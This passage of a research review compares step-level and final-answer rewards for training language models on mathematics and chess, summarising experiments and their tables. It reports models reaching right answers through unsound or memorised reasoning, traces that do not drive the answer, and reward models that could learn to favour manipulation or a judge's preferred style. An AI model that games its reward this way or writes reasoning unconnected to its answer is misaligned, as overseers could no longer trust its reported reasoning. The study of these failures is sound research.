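| SFT, then final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Five examples, then RL with an ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
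| SFT, then RL with an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, then RL with a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The first two rows compare the extremes of supervision: SFT needs a full human solution to every problem, which is hundreds of tokens, while final-answer RL needs only the answer, which is one to four tokens. Their final-answer errors were nearly equal, but final-answer RL had a much higher trace error. In one of its solutions, chosen as a bad case, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

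Most of the difference in trace error that Uesato and colleagues highlight comes from the model's starting point rather than the reward. They report 12.4 per cent at best for RL on final answers, against 3.8 per cent for SFT followed by RL with a PRM, but the model with 12.4 per cent never trained on human solutions. When the same final-answer RL started from the SFT model, and an ORM again picked the solution, trace error was 3.7 per cent. Without the ORM picking the solution, the SFT-based model's trace error was 12.1 per cent.

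The ranges in the table are wide because the raters often disagreed about which traces were wrong. The lower figure counts only the traces that both raters rejected, and the upper figure counts those that either rejected. Out of 200 solutions, 2.1 per cent is about four traces and 0.5 per cent is one. The raters gave the same verdict 87 per cent of the time, but most traces were sound, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen "unsound" traces, including one that they considered correct but the annotator had objected to because of a blank line.

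The claim that RL with an ORM repairs most of the damage depends on how errors are counted. For the models that started from five examples, trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. If only errors that both raters saw count, the figures are 2.1 and 2.6 per cent, and the improvement disappears. SFT followed by RL with a PRM has a lower trace error than the 12.4 per cent model at both ends of the range, though at the lower end the difference comes from a handful of traces.

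### How a reward model trained on answers can judge steps

RL with an ORM had the lowest trace error in the table, 3.4 per cent, even though an ORM is trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions on 913 steps with two sets of labels. The predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer-based labels, the kind used to train the ORM, only 77 per cent of the time.

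Part of the explanation is that the ORM scores each step without access to later ones. If a solution starts with 12 / 3 = 4 and then goes wrong with 4 + 2 = 6, the answer-based label marks both steps "incorrect". But when the ORM scores the first step, the best available clue is whether the work so far looks right, which is what the human label records.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a further reason. Learning to recognize a bad step is probably easier for the ORM than judging an answer directly, which would require it to solve the problem internally. The results on final steps support this. At that point the whole solution is visible, and the human labels differ from the final-answer labels only when unsound work has reached the right answer. The ORM still agreed more with the human labels than with the final-answer labels.

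An ORM can learn this way only if bad methods usually lead to wrong answers, as subtracting 4 does on most pen problems. It can then score the subtraction low even where it happens to give 8. Uesato and colleagues caution that mathematics may be unusually favourable. If users rate an assistant and manipulation improves the ratings, a reward model trained on those ratings will learn to score manipulation highly. Hard mathematics is also less favourable than arithmetic. The Qwen team found that a PRM trained on answer-derived labels missed almost every error in olympiad solutions that reached the right answer.

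The near tie between the ORM and the PRM in RL is also weaker evidence than it looks. The PRM started as a copy of the ORM, and its human labels covered only 1,560 solutions, so it had little chance to become different.

Sound traces had a practical benefit too. Uesato and colleagues let the models decline to answer the 30 per cent of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer error about fivefold for the SFT models, to 2.7 per cent in the best-documented case, but only threefold for the model that started from five examples and was trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can identify correct answers more easily when the steps are usually right, but they did not test this.

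### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues kept the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, fixed and trained only the reward models. They then tested each reward model with a best-of-N test on MATH problems, similar to the Qwen team's best-of-8 test. This measures how well a reward model chooses among solutions, but it doesn't show how RL on step rewards would affect the generator or whether the chosen solutions were sound.

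In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the largest process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It beat both the outcome reward model (ORM) and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. But the two reward models were trained on different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while only 14 per cent of the solutions in the PRM's set ended in the right answer.

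For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their small-scale simulation, in which the large PRM stands in for the annotators and the other models have about 200 times less pretraining compute. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem. Three series of reward models then trained on identical solutions with different labels:

- **Step labels from the large PRM.** Each step up to the first error gets a label. A step counts as an error if the large PRM gives it more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.
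- **A single label from the large PRM.** The solution counts as correct only if every step passes.
- **A single label from the answer key.** The solution counts as correct if the final answer is right.

If the large PRM judged the pens problem perfectly, the labels would be:

| Solution | Step labels | Single label, large PRM | Single label, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8 | Correct, correct | Correct | Correct |
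| 12 − 4 = 8 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| 12 / 3 = 4; 4 + 2 = 6 | Correct, incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The large PRM's single label improves on the answer key by rejecting solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Step labels also show where the error is. Reward models trained on step labels were the best at choosing solutions at every training set size, and those trained on the large PRM's single labels were noticeably better than those trained on the answer key's.

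Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's single label the fairer version of outcome supervision, because they think MATH has an unusual number of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader. For a developer, the answer key is the realistic alternative to step labels, because anyone who can produce the large PRM's single label already has a judge of individual steps and can get step labels at no extra cost. The experiment also equalises the number of solutions but not the cost of labelling them, and the large PRM was itself trained on PRM800K's human labels.

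"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of step feedback. In its curves, a little step feedback performs about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback performs better as the amounts of both increase. That explanation is plausible, since Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. But the two teams also used their reward models differently, and only one trained a generator.

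The PRM had an advantage at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM even did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM rates highly. Harder problems could also explain part of the PRM's advantage, since a reward model learns very little from one more failure when most attempts contain a mistake.

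In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same base models for both kinds of reward model. The PRM again beat the ORM on mathematics. But when they trained both on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law and health, the PRM no longer did better. An ORM that writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict performed best there.

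Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is label noise. The MMLU-Pro step labels came from a language model, and deliberately corrupting some of PRM800K's labels showed that an ordinary PRM is very sensitive to such noise. The second is solution length. A PRM's score usually depends on the worst step in a solution, so misjudging one step can make it reject a good solution. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, independently, it rejects 18 per cent of sound ten-step solutions and 55 per cent of forty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a PRM's expected error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded.

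Their analysis also counts it as a failure when a PRM rejects a solution that contains a wrong step but ends in the right answer. They describe these solutions as recoveries from error, and many must be. But 12 − 4 = 8 also fits that description, and a PRM should reject it. The result therefore shows that PRMs predict right answers poorly in such cases, not that they judge the reasoning poorly.

### Matching the reference solution, 2026

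Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used both signals as RL rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO and five attempts per problem. A program, not a reward model, computes their step reward. It compares the numbers in the model's steps with the intermediate results in GSM8K's reference solution. The reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty if the trace has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures of this reward and a final-answer reward.

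| Reward | Accuracy, % | Valid traces | Difference from reference length, in steps | Share of steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Final answer only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 final answer | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 steps, 0.5 final answer | 57.40 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 steps, 0.9 final answer | 49.30 | – | – | – |

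The accuracy figures cover all 1,319 test problems, and the three trace measures cover 45 of them. A trace is valid if it contains no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

The paper's abstract and results table conflict about the traces. According to the abstract, rewarding only steps gave higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference than rewarding only answers. The table shows the reverse on both measures. It also shows that rewarding only steps gave a lower share of matching steps, the quantity the step reward was meant to increase. The table is more likely to be right because the discussion of errors agrees with it. Palandye and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify mistakes, and it often found contradictions in the long traces of the model trained only on steps. Even so, the validity scores of 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 valid traces out of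 45, so the evidence is weak in either direction.

The ten-point difference in accuracy is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test problems, but each condition had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The 0.1/0.9 mixture did worse than the final-answer reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted, but chance variation between runs could also explain the result.

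If the difference is real, partial credit probably explains it. A model this weak will often fail all five attempts at a problem, and it then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO with a final-answer reward. A step reward still scores an attempt that got halfway above one that made no progress. The "steps only" reward also partly rewards the final answer, since the last result in a reference solution is normally the answer.

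Matching also penalizes valid solutions that differ from the reference. Someone could correctly solve the pens problem by calculating 12 × 2 = 24 and then 24 / 3 = 8, but the first step would get no credit if the reference uses 12 / 3 = 4 instead.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) had earlier used the same model and problems with only a final-answer reward. Language-model judges rated the traces more coherent after training, mainly on problems the model had newly learned to solve. In the table above, by contrast, final-answer reward lowered the share of valid traces from 0.56 to 0.40. Both findings may be true, because the earlier paper tested whether individual steps made local sense and explicitly warns against treating local coherence as validity.

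### Rewarding claims that a program can check, 2026

Ordinary reasoning is hard for a program to check because the same claim can be worded in many ways. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught the model to write in a fixed format, then rewarded it based on the claims it made. They called the method verifiable process supervision (VPS) and tested it mainly on chess puzzles, where a strong chess engine can be used to check the claims.

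Training has two stages. The first is SFT on 10,000 synthetic traces built from engine analyses, which teaches the model more about the format than about chess. Each trace covers three candidate moves in a set order and with set phrases. For each move, it lists whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how many pawns the advantage is worth, the likely continuation and the player's chance of winning. The trace ends with a recommended move.

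In the second stage the model writes its own traces under GRPO, and simple pattern matching extracts the claims. The total reward is

R = R_form + R_acc + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

R_form rewards the output format. R_acc rewards the final move according to a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. Each r is a score between 0 and 1 for one kind of claim, w is its weight, and λ was 1. A claimed win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, and the credit falls linearly to zero at 10 points. Consistency is also scored, meaning whether the model chooses the move to which it gave the highest win rate.

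The method adjusts the weight of each kind of claim during training. It keeps a running average μ of the score for each kind and sets the weight in proportion to exp((1 − μ) / T), where T controls how sharply the weights differ, with a minimum so that no claim drops out. All seven weights start at about 0.14. The model learned to recognise checks within 50 steps, and the weight for that task fell to 0.05, while the weight for predicting the continuation, the hardest task, rose to 0.24. Adaptive weights helped only a little after the standard SFT stage, but after SFT on a million positions they cut the error in win rates by 15 per cent compared with fixed weights.

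Kim and colleagues compared VPS with the same SFT followed by GRPO without the reasoning reward:

| Model and training | Best move found | Average win-rate error, percentage points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT only | 0.212 | 31.0 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only RL | 0.534 | 45.2 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 0.536 | 21.8 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT only | 0.215 | 34.6 | 0.978 |
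| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only RL | 0.541 | 73.2 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 0.545 | 28.6 | 0.985 |

Outcome-only RL more than doubled the share of best moves, but the written analysis became much worse. VPS found as many best moves without degrading the analysis. Its training steps took only slightly longer, about 630 seconds instead of 610, because the engine had analysed every position in advance.

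Kim and colleagues interpret the consistency of 0.312 as a model contradicting its own analysis on nearly 70 per cent of positions, but in many of these traces the model had probably stopped giving win rates. Their scoring counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and real estimates could hardly be off by 73 points on average. The pattern is clearer in the smaller Qwen3-4B, which had an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero after outcome-only RL. The model seems to have dropped claims that weren't rewarded, which leaves a reader without the reasoning behind the move but is different from contradicting that reasoning.

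VPS directly rewards consistency and accurate win rates, so improvement on them is expected. Two other tests are more independent of these rewards. In the first, three language models rated VPS traces higher than those of an outcome-only model with the same accuracy, at 3.4 against 2.6 out of 5 for Qwen3-8B, although this outcome-only model had not had the SFT stage and wrote free-form text. In the second, Kim and colleagues altered the order of the win rates in a trace and checked whether the final move changed. It did on 94 per cent of positions for the VPS model and 42 per cent for the model with SFT and outcome-only RL, so the VPS model's choice depended much more on what it had written.

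Another experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the source of the reasoning reward. Training took about 25 per cent longer, and other judges rated the traces well below those from VPS. The trained model had started writing as if thinking out loud, and GPT-4o-mini may have rewarded this because it resembled careful reasoning.

With Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, VPS rewarded correct arithmetic in each calculation and a final answer that matched the trace's conclusion, as well as a correct answer.

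| Training | Accuracy | True calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| SFT, then outcome-only RL | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| VPS | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Outcome-only RL slightly raised this model's share of true calculations, from 0.638 to 0.658, although the abstract says it degraded arithmetic within the steps. The share did fall in a second experiment on the untuned base version of the model, from 0.669 to 0.618. Consistency declined in both experiments. Rewarding only one of the two checks mainly improved results on that check, but rewarding consistency alone also raised the share of true calculations to 0.863.

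### Reading the four together

| Experiment | Use of the step feedback | What counts as a good step | Effect on right answers, compared with final-answer feedback | Effect on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 2022 | Expert iteration and choosing solutions | A person finds no major mistake | About equal | Better than final-answer RL from five examples, equal once both start from SFT |
| MATH, 2023 | Choosing solutions | A PRM trained on human labels accepts it | Better | Not measured |
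| GSM8K, 2026, reference matching | GRPO | Its number appears in the reference solution | Better, in single runs | Worse, on 45 problems |
| Chess, 2026 | GRPO | A chess engine agrees with the claim | Equal | Better |
| GSM8K, 2026, checked claims | GRPO | The arithmetic is true and the answer follows | Equal | Better |

Step feedback did not noticeably reduce accuracy, except with the 0.1/0.9 mixture. Lightman and colleagues called their result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Across all the experiments, "no tax" is a more cautious description, and it applies to small models and mostly easy problems.

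Whether step feedback raises accuracy may depend on how well final-answer reward already works. The two 2026 experiments on GSM8K used models of similar size. Final-answer reward took the newer Qwen3 model to 76 per cent, and step feedback added nothing, while the older Qwen2.5 model reached only 54 per cent with final-answer reward and gained ten points from step feedback. These results would make sense if step rewards mainly help a model that rarely succeeds, but a difference between two generations of models is weak evidence for that.

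The disagreement about traces has a clearer likely cause, which is whether step rewards were combined with a final-answer reward. Reference matching produced the worst traces when it was the only reward, and the best ones in that experiment when the final answer made up a tenth of the reward. VPS always included a reward for the outcome. Step feedback looks most useful as an addition to final-answer reward, and GRPO on step rewards alone did not produce good traces in any of these experiments.

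Only the 2023 experiment used competition mathematics, and it did not train a generator. The other mathematics experiments used GSM8K, whose reference solutions have between two and eleven steps. The models in these experiments differ greatly from current reasoning models, which write far longer traces and often go back to correct themselves.

The definitions of a good step also differ in whether they would catch the subtraction in the pens problem. A human rater should catch it, and a PRM trained on human labels might. The two GSM8K rewards from 2026 might both miss it. The subtraction passes both checks in VPS because 12 − 4 = 8 is arithmetically true and its conclusion matches the answer. It also passes reference matching if that method compares only numbers, because 8 appears in the reference solution.

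## Does rewarding right answers also teach sound reasoning?

Rewarding final answers may still favour sound traces, because they reach right answers more often than unsound ones. This argument is weaker when unsound traces often reach the right answer too.

Suppose a model produces 100 reasoning traces, of which 50 are sound, and 45 of the sound ones reach the right answer. If 5 of the 50 unsound traces also reach the right answer, keeping only the traces with right answers gives a set that is 90 per cent sound. If 30 of the unsound traces do, the set is only 60 per cent sound.

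| How often unsound traces end right | Sound share of right answers | Average GRPO advantage of sound traces | Average GRPO advantage of unsound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved the formulas behind the two advantage columns. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the rate at which sound traces end right, and β the rate for unsound ones. For large groups of attempts,

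average advantage of sound traces = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

average advantage of unsound traces = −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is higher than β, GRPO makes sound traces more likely on average. Wen and colleagues expect the effect to build on itself, because training should raise α and lower β.

But the averages hide differences among unsound traces. Suppose 50 per cent of traces are sound and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, 10 per cent jump to a memorised answer that is always right, and 40 per cent are blunders that always end in a wrong answer. Then α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, so the theorem applies. The average advantages are +0.70 for the sound traces, +0.90 for the memorised answers and −1.11 for the blunders, so training reinforces the memorised answers more than the sound reasoning. Once most of the blunders are gone, β is higher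 than α and the theorem's condition fails. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail in this way when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

### Counting only sound solutions

Experiments by Wen and colleagues address a dispute about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts ends in the right answer. Other researchers had found that a base model catches up with its RL-trained version on this measure when K is large, which suggested that RL mostly increases the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce. Wen and colleagues replied that the base model reaches many of its correct answers through bad reasoning. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct.

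If G attempts include C right answers, the chance that K attempts drawn from them include at least one is

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K replaces C with D, the number of right answers with correct traces. In the GRPO example, two of the four attempts at the pens problem gave the right answer, but only one of those had a correct trace. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 83 per cent, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent.

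Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on final answers. The base model caught up in Pass@K, as in the earlier work, but the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 benchmarks. RL did not improve performance on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

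One of the base model's solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, even though the answer could have been any whole number up to 999. The problem concerns every rhombus ABCD with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin, and asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for all of them. The model assumed that the rhombus is a square, for which BD² would be 960. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

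Wen and colleagues also repeated the RL training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct traces. This share rose slowly but steadily from the first steps, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Miracle steps

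In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers, then collected four solutions to each of 170 competition and olympiad questions. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions. In the paper's comparison of human and automatic verdicts, they found flawed reasoning behind 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38 per cent.

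The paper sorts 131 flawed solutions into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
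| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are much worse than others. Failing to check that x is not zero leaves a gap in an argument that may otherwise be fine, whereas a solution with a miracle step has no argument at the crucial point. The 38 per cent figure would be lower under a more lenient standard.

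To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 per cent for problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent for problems with other flaws. Sixty-four blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 6.4 per cent of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during pretraining, but call the evidence correlational. If so, miracle steps are a real example of the memorised answers that GRPO can favour over sound reasoning.

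Stronger models made similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which all of their small model's correct answers had contained flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, although o4-mini's answers were so terse that the annotators had trouble judging the steps.

For larger tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. The small model reached a right answer with acceptable reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts on 26.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. This verified pass rate was 31.2 percentage points lower than its standard pass rate, and it levelled off at around 64 attempts while the standard rate kept rising.

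Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few false accusations, but their own counts contradict this. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. About a quarter of its rejections were therefore wrong. The figure of 98 per cent precision in the paper is for recognising sound solutions. The errors are worst on the easiest benchmark, where more than half of its rejections were wrong:

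| Benchmark | Right answers checked | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

The selection argument also depends heavily on the problems used. In the human column, right answers had sound reasoning 86 per cent of the time on MATH500 but less than half the time on OlympiadBench.

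### Rewarding a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rewarding the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps. A 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to score solutions against these rubrics, and its score replaced the final-answer reward.

The verified pass rate on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent, again with 1,024 attempts. The gap to the standard rate shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so the standard rate must have risen by about 26 points. Most of the improvement in the verified rate therefore came from reaching right answers on more problems, and a smaller part came from better reasoning behind those answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the verified rate rose by about eleven problems.

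Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, an increase Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, and this exclusion favours a model trained to earn full marks. The change was much smaller when people checked the solutions. They found flaws in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers, or 33 per cent, compared with 38 per cent with final-answer reward, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The number of right answers with sound reasoning grew more noticeably, from 251 to 304.

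### Does the model use its trace?

A trace can also be irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and record the probability P that the model now gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with the probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two distributions are identical:

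CIR = average over k of JS(P after k tokens, P after the full trace)

If the model gives the answer "8 dollars" a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and that probability never changes, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 60 of 100 tokens and 0.9 after that, the divergence is 0.53 bits for the first 60 tokens and zero for the rest, so CIR is 0.32.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the final answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't.

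Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The trace 12 − 4 = 8 could score well on both, because the model may have relied on the subtraction and anyone can complete it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with final-answer reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it started to reason. Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

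The effect of training on the reasoning trace depended heavily on the task. In geometry, training produced concrete calculations that led to the answer. In matrix manipulation, accuracy improved, but the trace became a vague plan with no intermediate results. On Futoshiki, a logic puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's entire trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

Many of these tasks don't seem to require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than models trained with reasoning. They scored 18 points lower on the other tasks.

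On the hardest MATH problems, final-answer reward raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But the trace the paper prints as an example of clearer reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5.

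Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, tested on eight low-scoring tasks, was SFT on o3-mini traces before RL. Without SFT, CIR ended near 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Even two or eight traces raised SR to about 0.5, and 64 traces raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Final accuracy was also higher, at 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets versus 0.3 without SFT.

The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the final-answer reward. Training on either one generally raised both, with similar final accuracy. Yu and colleagues checked that the model wasn't just repeating the question in its trace by removing any paraphrase of the question, and SR still improved. The new traces were more specific but not always sensible. In one, a model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with large unexplained numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

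### Do the two sides disagree?

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, whereas Mang and colleagues examined models only after training. We therefore can't tell whether final-answer RL raised or lowered the 38 per cent share of flawed reasoning found after it. Both teams' results are consistent with final-answer RL making reasoning sounder while still leaving many right answers that rest on unsound reasoning.

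The ReasoningGym results also fit the selection argument. If a model can get the answer without relying on its trace, good and bad traces lead to correct answers equally often, so α equals β and the average advantage of both is zero. Final-answer reward then does not favor good traces. On hard mathematics, the model needs its trace to reach the answer, so the reward improves the trace.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more directly conflicting results in *FAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math, the dataset that Wen and colleagues used, and also tracked the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but that share stayed at around 30 per cent.

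The mix of problems may explain part of this. Ding and colleagues found that right answers with flawed reasoning are most common on problems that a model rarely solves. As a model improves, more of its right answers come from such problems. Suppose the share of right answers with flawed reasoning falls from 20 to 10 per cent on easy problems and from 60 to 50 per cent on hard ones, while hard problems grow from 10 to 40 per cent of all right answers. The overall flawed share then rises from 24 to 26 per cent, even though the reasoning has improved on both kinds of problem. Wen and colleagues calculated the share for each question and kept easy and hard questions separate, which limits this effect.

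The judges may explain another part. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B. The latter found that many models are overcritical and reject solutions for trivial reasons, such as an unsimplified fraction, which makes improvement look smaller. With Gemini's error rates, a fall in the true share of flawed solutions from 20 to 10 per cent would look like a fall from 33 to 25 per cent.

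Wen and colleagues had their judge check each trace three times and reported results for traces that passed once, twice or every time. Repetition reduces random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes consistently. They also told the judge to count missing steps as errors, so some of the measured improvement could come from the trained model writing out its arguments more fully. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, mainly on difficult problems. CIR needs no judge, and SR changed little when Yu and colleagues switched its judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1-mini.

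Ding and colleagues also found that flawed solutions can be useful early in training. Penalising them as heavily as wrong answers slowed early progress but led to better results later. Their method, FAPO, gives 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. A flawed solution has a positive advantage as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions in its group. The four attempts at the pens problem would earn 1, 0, −1 and −1, which gives the flawed subtraction an advantage of +0.30. If one of the wrong attempts became sound, the subtraction's advantage would be −0.30. FAPO lowered the share of flawed solutions and raised accuracy on AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B both to label the flaw detector's training data and to judge the results, although they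 also checked some traces by hand.

In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning without language-model judges. They took traces from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, kept the first 90 per cent of each and let the model finish it again. When short traces on hard problems had originally reached the right answer, only 74 per cent of the new endings did. So even with most of the reasoning done, the answer often still depended on chance. Like step labels from sampled completions, this test can't detect faulty reasoning that consistently leads to the right answer, as in the 12 − 4 = 8 example.

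Qian and colleagues then used the average result of eight new endings as the reward. When this reward favoured an attempt with a wrong answer, they gave the attempt a correct ending. After training on mathematics, one of the models scored 95.4 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5 per cent for ordinary GRPO, but generating attempts took about twice as much compute. Both scores are probably somewhat too high because they chose each run's best checkpoint by its AIME scores.

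## What does a model learn by imitating verified traces?

Models trained with final-answer rewards reach many right answers through flawed reasoning. The obvious alternative is to collect good reasoning and train the model to imitate it. Most developers check only the final answers of the traces they collect, not the reasoning. Some experiments suggest that this does little harm, because models trained on deliberately wrong traces sometimes answer as well as models trained on correct ones. Researchers reach a different conclusion when they also examine the traces these models write.

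### Where the traces come from

People wrote the solutions in the older training sets, including 7,473 for GSM8K and 7,500 for MATH. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes such solutions as fully correct and carefully verified. Such solutions take a long time to write, so most recent sets use traces from a stronger teacher model, which a smaller student model then copies. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts as examples. It also notes that developers may cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so a student can copy a trace that never reaches its answer.

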